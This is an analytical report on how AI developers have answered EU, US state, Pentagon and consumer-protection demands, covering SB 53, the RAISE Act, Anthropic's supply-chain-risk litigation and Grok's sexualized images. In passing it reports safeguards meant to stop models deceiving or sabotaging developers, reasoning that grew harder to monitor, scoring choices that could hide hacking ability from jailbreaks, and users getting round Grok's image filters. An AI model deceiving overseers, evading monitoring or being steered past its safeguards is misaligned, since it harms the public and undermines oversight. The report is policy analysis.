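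So far, the public record does not show that signing brings lighter treatment. The two companies the Commission has named in connection with its safety requests are both signatories. Incidents drew attention to them, and the code was never meant to protect a signatory from questions about a hack. On copyright, the AI Office selected companies by their behavior, writing to those that hadn't published the required summary of training data or had ignored informal questions. Virkkunen gave the best hint of a benefit when she said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Signatories have a standing forum for this, a task force chaired by the AI Office, but she didn't say that the developers she had skipped were signatories. It is also not public whether Meta received a request, and the company didn't immediately answer when Euractiv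 asked.

A small staff may limit how much the office can enforce the law. Its AI safety unit had about 40 people in the fall of 2026, and a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In November, civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

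The EU's AI Office would have time to build a case. Under draft procedural rules, any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year limit for imposing fines, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

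These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When any covered developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's capabilities and intended uses. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment in that report. According to the law firm O'Melveny, they must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

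Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report doesn't need much detail. It must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and what the law firm Goodwin (2025) calls a "short and plain statement" of what happened.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but has a shorter reporting deadline and higher fines for repeat violations.

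| | EU AI Act and code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who sees the safety framework | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public | The public |
| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours |
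| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company that qualifies as a large developer, and far less for OpenAI or Google. Bad publicity is probably the larger threat. The main advantage of the American laws is that customers, journalists and rivals can read a company's framework and compare it with what the company does.

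California has no systematic way to verify compliance with SB 53, so it must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions, according to *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report substantial dangers or violations. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists."

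Nobody outside the state government can yet count the incident reports. The state must publish anonymized totals each year starting January 1, 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

### Did the companies change their minds about regulation?

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a stricter California bill that would have required independent audits and let the state sue developers over serious harm. Anthropic asked for amendments and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

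A year later the companies were more supportive. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI and Meta welcomed the law after Newsom signed it, although OpenAI had earlier asked him to let developers meet California's requirements by following the EU code or a federal testing agreement.

The bills changed more than the companies did. A California Assembly committee analysis lists lawmakers' concessions to SB 53's opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, excluded smaller models, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law through regulations. The remaining requirements were close to what the leading developers already did voluntarily.

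The same thing happened in New York. The legislature's version of the RAISE Act would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's, and OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the result. The companies' approval of these laws is therefore weak evidence that they would accept stricter ones.

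### How two safety frameworks can both satisfy the law

Among other things, SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside evaluators. The law doesn't specify the level of danger or the test for it. The EU code is more demanding because signatories must justify their criteria for acceptable risk. However, Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that signatories still decide for themselves what counts as an adequate justification.

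She draws her examples from the companies' public documents and decisions, and one concerns refusals. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model that refuses a task in a test of its abilities may still be able to do it. In the safety report for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI counts such refusals as completed tasks, which means it would rather overestimate the model than miss a dangerous ability.

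Developers can reach different results under the same commitment if they score tests differently. Suppose developers A and B both promise to add safeguards to any model that completes at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks. They test identical models, which complete 50 tasks, fail 35 and refuse 15. Developer A counts refusals as successes, scores 65 and must add the safeguards. Developer B counts them as failures, scores 50 and can release the model without them.

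Both developers could satisfy SB 53 if each published its framework, followed it and reported the result honestly. But Developer B's product is riskier, because a jailbreak might turn some of those 15 refusals into working attacks. In Europe, the AI Office could run the test itself or ask Developer B to justify its scoring. California has no equivalent routine check, so someone would have to notice the scoring rule and object.

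Frameworks can also let developers decide how to act on a test result. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but still released the model. It treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. Another developer could have delayed release after the same result.

Developers have similar flexibility in using outside evaluators. Anthropic didn't give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. A developer that promised outside testing "where appropriate" in its framework could make both decisions.

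Developers differ on which of their safety documents they expect to be legally binding. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This lets it make ambitious promises in the voluntary policy with less risk that a prosecutor will enforce them. Critics of OpenAI have tried to use the law to enforce its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework.

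In the best-known alleged breach of SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's safety framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high, and the safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work by itself for long periods, which it believed this one couldn't.

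Fortune (2026) reported that critics rejected both parts of that defense. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found no ambiguity. The Midas Project said that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A developer chooses its own safety plan, can change it as needed, and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

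The group's last argument seems the strongest. Experts could disagree on the technical question of whether the model had enough autonomy, but OpenAI wrote the rule and could have amended it before the launch. If developers can escape liability by arguing that their own rules are unclear, SB 53 favors companies with vague frameworks over those that make precise promises.

No court has settled that question in this case. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but did not confirm or deny an investigation.

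## What happens when a developer refuses a government demand?

In early 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for fewer safeguards, although governments usually ask AI developers for more. Anthropic refused. The government then labeled the company a risk to national security, and rivals took over its classified work. Anthropic sued in two courts and won in one, but has so far lost in the other.

### The demand and the deadline

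In July 2025, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems, according to Just Security's *Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*. Anthropic's terms ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved.

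In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department to put the phrase "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been negotiating with the department since late 2025. *Read the Emails Revealing How Anthropic’s Pentagon Relationship Fell Apart* (Ramkumar, Somerville and Esteban, 2026) describes emails with Under Secretary Emil Michael that show months of argument over limits on use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave him until February 27 to accept the new term.

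Amodei refused the demand a day before the deadline. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) explains his objections to surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He thinks surveillance law is out of date because the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to stay within the law would not prevent that. His objection to the weapons is mostly about reliability. He accepts that they may one day be critical to national defense, but says today's models aren't dependable enough to run them. He offered to work with the department on improving reliability, and says it did not accept.

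The department had threatened to drop Anthropic, to designate it a supply chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force the limits out. Amodei noted that the last two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential. (The June export control order, which Anthropic obeyed, was legally binding, whereas nobody can ordinarily be made to sign a contract.)

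### One label, two laws, two courts

A supply chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

Between February 27 and March 3, President Trump and Hegseth applied it to Anthropic, told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists all three steps. The formal letter was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) interprets it to mean that a contractor can't use Claude as a direct part of its Pentagon work but can use it for everything else. Under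 that reading, an aircraft maker would have to keep Claude out of its fighter jet contract but could use it in its airliner division. The department also ordered its own staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. It filed its challenge under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 in a federal trial court in San Francisco, and its challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

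In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures, calling the designation "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious," according to Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*. The Justice Department appealed. In late August, Lin ruled for Anthropic again, this time in a final judgment. She concluded that officials had meant to punish the company publicly for the "arrogance" of its criticism, Fortune reported. Part of her evidence was that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). This is a good point, but the Pentagon might also have done so if it badly wanted Claude and objected only to the terms.

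The Washington judges were much more deferential. In April they declined to pause the second designation. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military procurement in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude's continued presence in its systems as a security risk, and that weighing the dangers of new technology was the secretary's job.

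The judges disagreed about whether a supplier can be a supply chain risk without intending harm. At the oral argument in May, Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry about unpredictability, as Katsas and Rao described it in May, applies to every frontier model, including the ones that replaced Claude, whereas Anthropic stood out because it insisted on limits.

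On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not yet decided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would rehear the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

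Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that only one of the two designations remains in effect for now. Contractors therefore still can't use Claude for Pentagon work, and Anthropic's win in San Francisco has not restored that business.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI signed

xAI agreed to put Grok on classified systems in the week of Anthropic's deadline. OpenAI signed on the day of the deadline itself, in a deal that Sam Altman later called "definitely rushed." By May 1 the Pentagon had classified contracts with seven companies, including Google, according to Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. All seven accepted "any lawful use," according to Claw Times, relaying The Guardian.

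OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces parts of the company's contract. The department may use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes," the phrase Anthropic had rejected, but further clauses qualify this permission.

OpenAI ended up close to Anthropic's position on surveillance. The first version of its agreement barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which left room for monitoring under some constraints. On March 2, OpenAI and the department added that nobody may "intentionally" use the system for "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals." The addition also covers the use of commercially acquired personal data, a practice Amodei had complained about. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using the models. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate"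 still leave a gap for Americans' data that the military picks up while watching someone else.

OpenAI's weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control." If the department changed its policy, the clause would seem to allow this. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today. But the published passages give a version date for only one policy, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which they cite for testing requirements rather than human control.

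OpenAI relies more on technical limits than on wording. It runs the models in its own cloud rather than on devices such as drones, keeps control of its classifiers, and involves staff with security clearances. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. Running models only in the cloud would rule out a drone that has to work without a connection, but it less clearly rules out a cloud model choosing targets for a weapon that stays connected.

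One version of OpenAI's contract, disclosed through a lawsuit, described models with "minimal refusal rates," according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says this was a draft and that it rejected the language. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then retracted the statement. The corresponding section of the final February agreement is blacked out, so outsiders can't tell whether it contains the language.

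Much less is public about the other two. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reports that OpenAI's February agreement has a "System Oversight" section, which is also blacked out, and that the released papers for Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence that the companies' terms differ, because the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's contracts for classified networks.

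Accounts of xAI's deal conflict. Just Security cites reporting that the deal had no restrictions. According to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, said that OpenAI and xAI had both accepted a package with references to existing law and some agreed safety mechanisms. He described it as the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected." Even if Lewin is right, Anthropic received its offer before OpenAI obtained its stronger surveillance clause, and no public evidence shows that Anthropic could have had that wording before its deadline.

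### Who supported Anthropic, and did it matter?

Just Security urged the leading labs to refuse together, arguing that they had leverage over the Pentagon because so few frontier models were available, but only if they used it collectively. xAI had already signed when Just Security updated the article on February 25.

OpenAI told the government that the designation was wrong, asked it to offer every lab the same terms, and urged it to settle with Anthropic. OpenAI said it had signed partly to calm the conflict, but signing that day gave the Pentagon a replacement for Claude while Anthropic was holding out.

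Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities in March, and filed again in April. Four technology trade associations, 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups and a group of Catholic theologians also filed briefs supporting Anthropic. The docket lists only one outside brief supporting the government, by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration.

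None of this support is known to have stopped a company from signing. Google's classified contract became public about a week after its employees' second brief. Critics might at most claim credit for OpenAI's March 2 amendment, which followed days of public argument over the deal. OpenAI says only that it wanted to make its principles as clear as possible.

### Who should decide what the military does with a model?

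The government's case starts from accountability, since Americans can vote out a president who misuses a weapon but not a company's chief executive. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he argues that it can't reasonably become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." Some critics of the industry share part of this worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that decisions in war are state obligations and that companies shouldn't be making them.

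Amodei agrees that the military makes military decisions, and says that Anthropic never objected to a particular operation. His two limits covered whole categories of use and were in the contract from the start, so "veto" is a somewhat unfair word. He also argues that "lawful" gives little protection if Congress hasn't yet caught up with what AI can do. Just Security adds that the meaning of "lawful" can depend on classified interpretations by the same officials who want to use the model, and that a supplier can't check compliance inside classified systems.

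This last point also undermines Anthropic's own limits. Amodei told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether his company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. A supplier that knows so little about how the military uses its model would struggle to notice a breach of contract. OpenAI's technical controls are a better answer in principle, if they work as OpenAI describes.

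The accountability argument best supports changing suppliers, which nobody disputes the Pentagon may do. Amodei called that choice the department's prerogative, and Lin's March ruling left the department free to make it. Notice & Comment, a Yale administrative law blog, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. The department needs a further reason to restrict other companies' use of Claude. The best available reason is that a contractor's software could carry Anthropic's limits into systems the Pentagon depends on. That would justify keeping Claude out of Pentagon work, but not the ban on all business with Anthropic that Hegseth first announced.

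### Does a refusal hold when rivals can supply the same service?

Anthropic kept its two limits, and the Pentagon got frontier models from other developers without those limits. Michael said that by September 10 the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work to other developers and expected to finish that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok faster. Michael is not a neutral judge, but the speed of the move suggests that the rivals' models were good enough.

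Anthropic's leverage was greatest in the first weeks, when the military had no substitute ready. US Central Command reportedly kept using Claude in the bombing of Iran after Hegseth's ban, including to identify targets. Anthropic chose not to use this leverage and offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost throughout the transition, because it did not want to deprive troops of tools during a war. Had it been willing to cut off service, it would have put far more pressure on the Pentagon but also given the government a much better argument that it was a supply chain risk.

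Anthropic gave the D.C. Circuit evidence that its refusal could cost it contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, many times the value of its original Pentagon contract.

The next developer to refuse will probably have less leverage. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake, and the Pentagon now has several, so it can drop any one of them with little disruption. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the developer will also have to consider whether it could lose its other defense industry customers by refusing.

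## How have chatbot makers answered regulators' demands to protect the public?

Regulators responsible for protecting children, consumers and personal data have often made the same or very similar demands of several chatbot makers. The companies usually made small fixes quickly. They took longer to remove a feature or stop serving a group of users, and mostly did so under pressure from lawsuits or after a country had blocked the product. Few cases have ended in a penalty, and an Italian court annulled the best-known fine.

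### Companion chatbots and children

In August 2025, internal documents showed that Meta had approved AI assistants that could "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* reports that Brazil responded on August 15 by giving Meta 72 hours to remove sexual chatbots with childlike personas. Three days later, the Texas attorney general opened investigations of Meta's AI Studio and of Character.AI, where users chat with invented characters.

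On August 25, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and most other large chatbot makers, including OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Apple. *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (Tennessee Attorney General, 2025) calls the letter a warning to stop hurting children. The letter had no legal force, but the attorneys general who signed it can sue.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, followed on September 11 with orders to seven companies. Insurance Journal's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) lists them as Alphabet, OpenAI, Meta, Meta's subsidiary Instagram, Snap, xAI and Character Technologies, the developer of Character.AI. The orders required the companies to provide information, such as how old users are, how often chatbots have sexual conversations with minors, and how developers test for harm, but did not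 require them to change their products.

Several companies changed their products anyway, though not always because of the FTC.

| Company | Main changes for minors | Likely prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers, December 2024; no open-ended chat for under-18s from November 25, 2025, with new age checks | Families' lawsuits, then regulators' questions |
| OpenAI | Parental controls, September 2025; software that estimates a user's age, January 2026 | A family's lawsuit |
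| Meta | No romantic or self-harm conversations with teenagers, August 2025; pause in teenagers' access to AI characters, January 2026 | The leaked documents, then perhaps an approaching trial |
| Google | Gemini for under-13s, under parental controls, 2025 | A product launch, not a demand |
| Snap | A switch for parents to turn off its My AI chatbot, January 2024 | Earlier than the letter and the orders |
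| xAI | A "Kids Mode" for Grok, late 2025 | Unclear |

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025. The company promised parental controls a week later and launched them on September 29. Both OpenAI and Meta announced limits on conversations about suicide the week before the FTC issued its orders, according to Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry*, so the orders can't have prompted those announcements.

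The attorneys general had written one day before the Raines sued, so timing alone can't show whether the letter or the lawsuit led OpenAI to act. The new controls are a better clue because they included alerts to parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress. Such distress was the subject of the lawsuit, while the letter mainly concerned sexual conversations. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had unusual leverage, because OpenAI needed their states not to oppose its corporate restructuring. Both raised child safety with the company in early September.

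Character.AI made the largest change but took more than a year. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. It first added warnings and a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors, citing news reports and questions from regulators. The day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. By its own estimate, Character.AI lost roughly a tenth of its users through the change, which may explain why it tried milder measures first.

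Meta could make a similar change at less cost because AI characters are a small part of its business. In January 2026, shortly before a child safety trial in New Mexico, it paused teenagers' access to the characters but let them keep using its general assistant.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against both ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. On March 30, 2023, it imposed an "immediate temporary limitation" on ChatGPT (quoted in Lewis Silkin, *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again*, 2025). Ten days earlier, a data breach had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI responded to the order by blocking users in Italy and refunding its subscribers there.

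In April, the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order, and OpenAI restored the service on April 28. By then it had expanded its privacy notices, given Europeans a way to object to the use of their data for training, and added a screen asking users to confirm their age. A child could click through that screen, but the Garante had given OpenAI until the fall to build a real age check. OpenAI could return within a month partly because the Garante didn't require it to meet every condition first.

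On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies that operate DeepSeek what personal data they collected and where they stored it. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

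DeepSeek's answer was legally weak because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. But OpenAI later won its own dispute with the Garante on jurisdictional grounds.

In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis, and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on March 18, 2026. The ruling annulled both the fine and the campaign order, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) by Wilson Sonsini, OpenAI's law firm.

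The court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a base in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no EU base at the time of the breach, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, but it had one in Ireland by the time of the fine. The Garante got more from its emergency order than from its fine, because the changes OpenAI made in 2023 had been part of ChatGPT for almost three years when the court ruled.

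OpenAI had no base in the EU, and neither it nor DeepSeek had an establishment in Italy when the Garante acted. Having local offices and staff is therefore a weaker explanation for how the two companies behaved. OpenAI had paying subscribers in Europe, and other European regulators were beginning to examine ChatGPT. DeepSeek had less to lose because its chatbot was free.

DeepSeek has cooperated with some other regulators. In February 2025, after South Korea's privacy commission raised similar concerns, DeepSeek appointed a local representative, suspended new downloads and admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law. The app returned to Korean stores in late April. In Italy, the competition authority closed a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek agreed to warn users more clearly that its chatbot can invent facts, which is much easier than justifying the storage of Europeans'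 data in China.

### Sexualized images made with Grok

On December 23 and 24, 2025, xAI gave users of the social network X a button for editing any image on the site with Grok, including other people's photos. Users began using it to undress real people in photos, sometimes with innocent-looking words such as "paint" or "floss." X and xAI say they started investigating on December 28, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images between December 29 and January 8, including more than 23,000 of children. The commissioner did not endorse a figure but noted that the companies did not deny such images were present.

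Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025 (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*). Virginia's attorney general alleges that xAI's published instructions told Grok to "assume good intent" and set few limits on sexual content.

Governments responded within days. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5 and gave it until January 9 to explain itself (Ofcom, 2026). X met the deadline, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on January 12. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok.

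xAI restricted the feature in two steps. On January 9, it limited image generation and editing through the @Grok account, which answers users publicly on X, to paying subscribers. Virginia's attorney general says this "simply made that generation profitable," Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports. On January 14, X announced that the account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. It also announced a geoblock, which stops users from making such images in countries where they are illegal, as RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* describes.

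The restrictions seem to have reduced the number of images without removing the ability to make them. The nonprofit AI Forensics analyzed more than 20,000 Grok images from the week after Christmas and found that over half showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13 and 14, the share was close to 10 percent. Because most of that drop came before the stricter rules could have had much effect, the paywall or the public outcry probably contributed more. The figures don't show which of the people pictured had consented.

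The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters later found Grok still produced sexualized images even when users said the subjects had not consented. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on Grok's own website, along with public guides to getting around the restrictions. xAI may not know the scale of the problem, since it told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable way to count such images on the standalone service.

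The main gap was that standalone app and website, which Virginia's attorney general alleges still let users make these images after X announced its January changes. British law has a similar gap. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on standalone Grok, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find by searching. But X's editing button had sent users to the standalone site.

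X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner disagreed, because the companies built the tool, host it and earn money from it. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI has also sued a South Carolina man for allegedly making child sexual abuse material with Grok, its first such case. A company that mainly blames users has less reason to limit the product for everyone.

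The official cases have produced few final results.

| Authority | Action in 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok in January | Access back by early February, after X promised safeguards |
| Canada's privacy commissioner | Opened an investigation on January 15 | Found in June that the companies had broken privacy law; no fine |
| Ofcom | Opened an investigation on January 12 | Still open in October, with a narrower scope |
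| European Commission | Opened an investigation on January 26 | No decision by December 3 |
| Virginia and Oregon | Sued on November 23 | Pending |

Canada's privacy commissioner recommended that X suspend the Grok function until it had comprehensive privacy safeguards, according to JURIST's *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent* (2026). The commissioner cannot issue orders. The companies rejected the findings but promised quarterly reports and independent audits of their safeguards until they have fully resolved the problem, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026). An audit could show whether the safeguards work, which X's January announcements did not do.

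The European Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding its features to the platform, as the Digital Services Act requires (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect in early December 2026, but Vergnolle doubts that a new law will help if regulators don't enforce the existing ones.

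### Why some changes took days and others months

X's record offers the best comparison because it shows how one company responded to different demands. When Ofcom told X that some unverified accounts could still see pornography, X made immediate changes, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). In November 2026, X confirmed that it had stopped training models on information about other people gathered by its Grok Bot agent, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026). Neither change removed something that users paid for. But sexual content was a selling point for Grok, which xAI had marketed with a "spicy mode," and the restrictions on it were partial.

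The Irish request also suggests that companies take past enforcement into account. In 2024, the same regulator took X to court before the company agreed to stop training Grok on Europeans' posts, but in 2026 a request was enough. X's European headquarters are in Dublin, so a local presence may matter after all, at least when the regulator has shown that it will use its powers.

A block can take effect within days, while Ofcom says investigations typically take months. X announced its stricter rules within a week of the Indonesian and Malaysian blocks, but it also faced a new investigation in Britain and another in California, so the blocks may not have been decisive. Blocking failed against DeepSeek in Italy, where the company had little revenue to protect. Democracies may also be reluctant to block sites. Ofcom needs a court order to do so, and says the law sets a high bar because of the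 possible effect on free expression.

Lawsuits don't require a regulator to act first, and damages can grow with the number of victims. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation. Before its stock market listing, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, estimated Grok's legal risks at more than €460 million, Clubic reports. But a lawsuit doesn't guarantee a fast or complete response. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised parental controls, which it could add while keeping its teenage users. Character.AI kept open-ended chat for minors for another 13 months after its first major lawsuit. Ending it meant giving up the activity that had attracted those users.

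## Who gains and who loses when developers comply differently?

Uneven compliance most visibly hurts users, who lose a product or find that it refuses ordinary requests. Rivals can gain customers, but the best-known example, the growth of Chinese models in the summer of 2026, had more to do with price than with the June export order. Regulators could learn a lot by comparing developers' methods, though the secrecy of the American process makes that difficult.

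### What users lost

Fable 5's users went without it for 19 days in June 2026, but they could still use Anthropic's older models and its rivals' models. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few businesses can have come to depend on it. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a study of the episode on a personal website, reports that the research firm Forrester thought this limited the direct losses.

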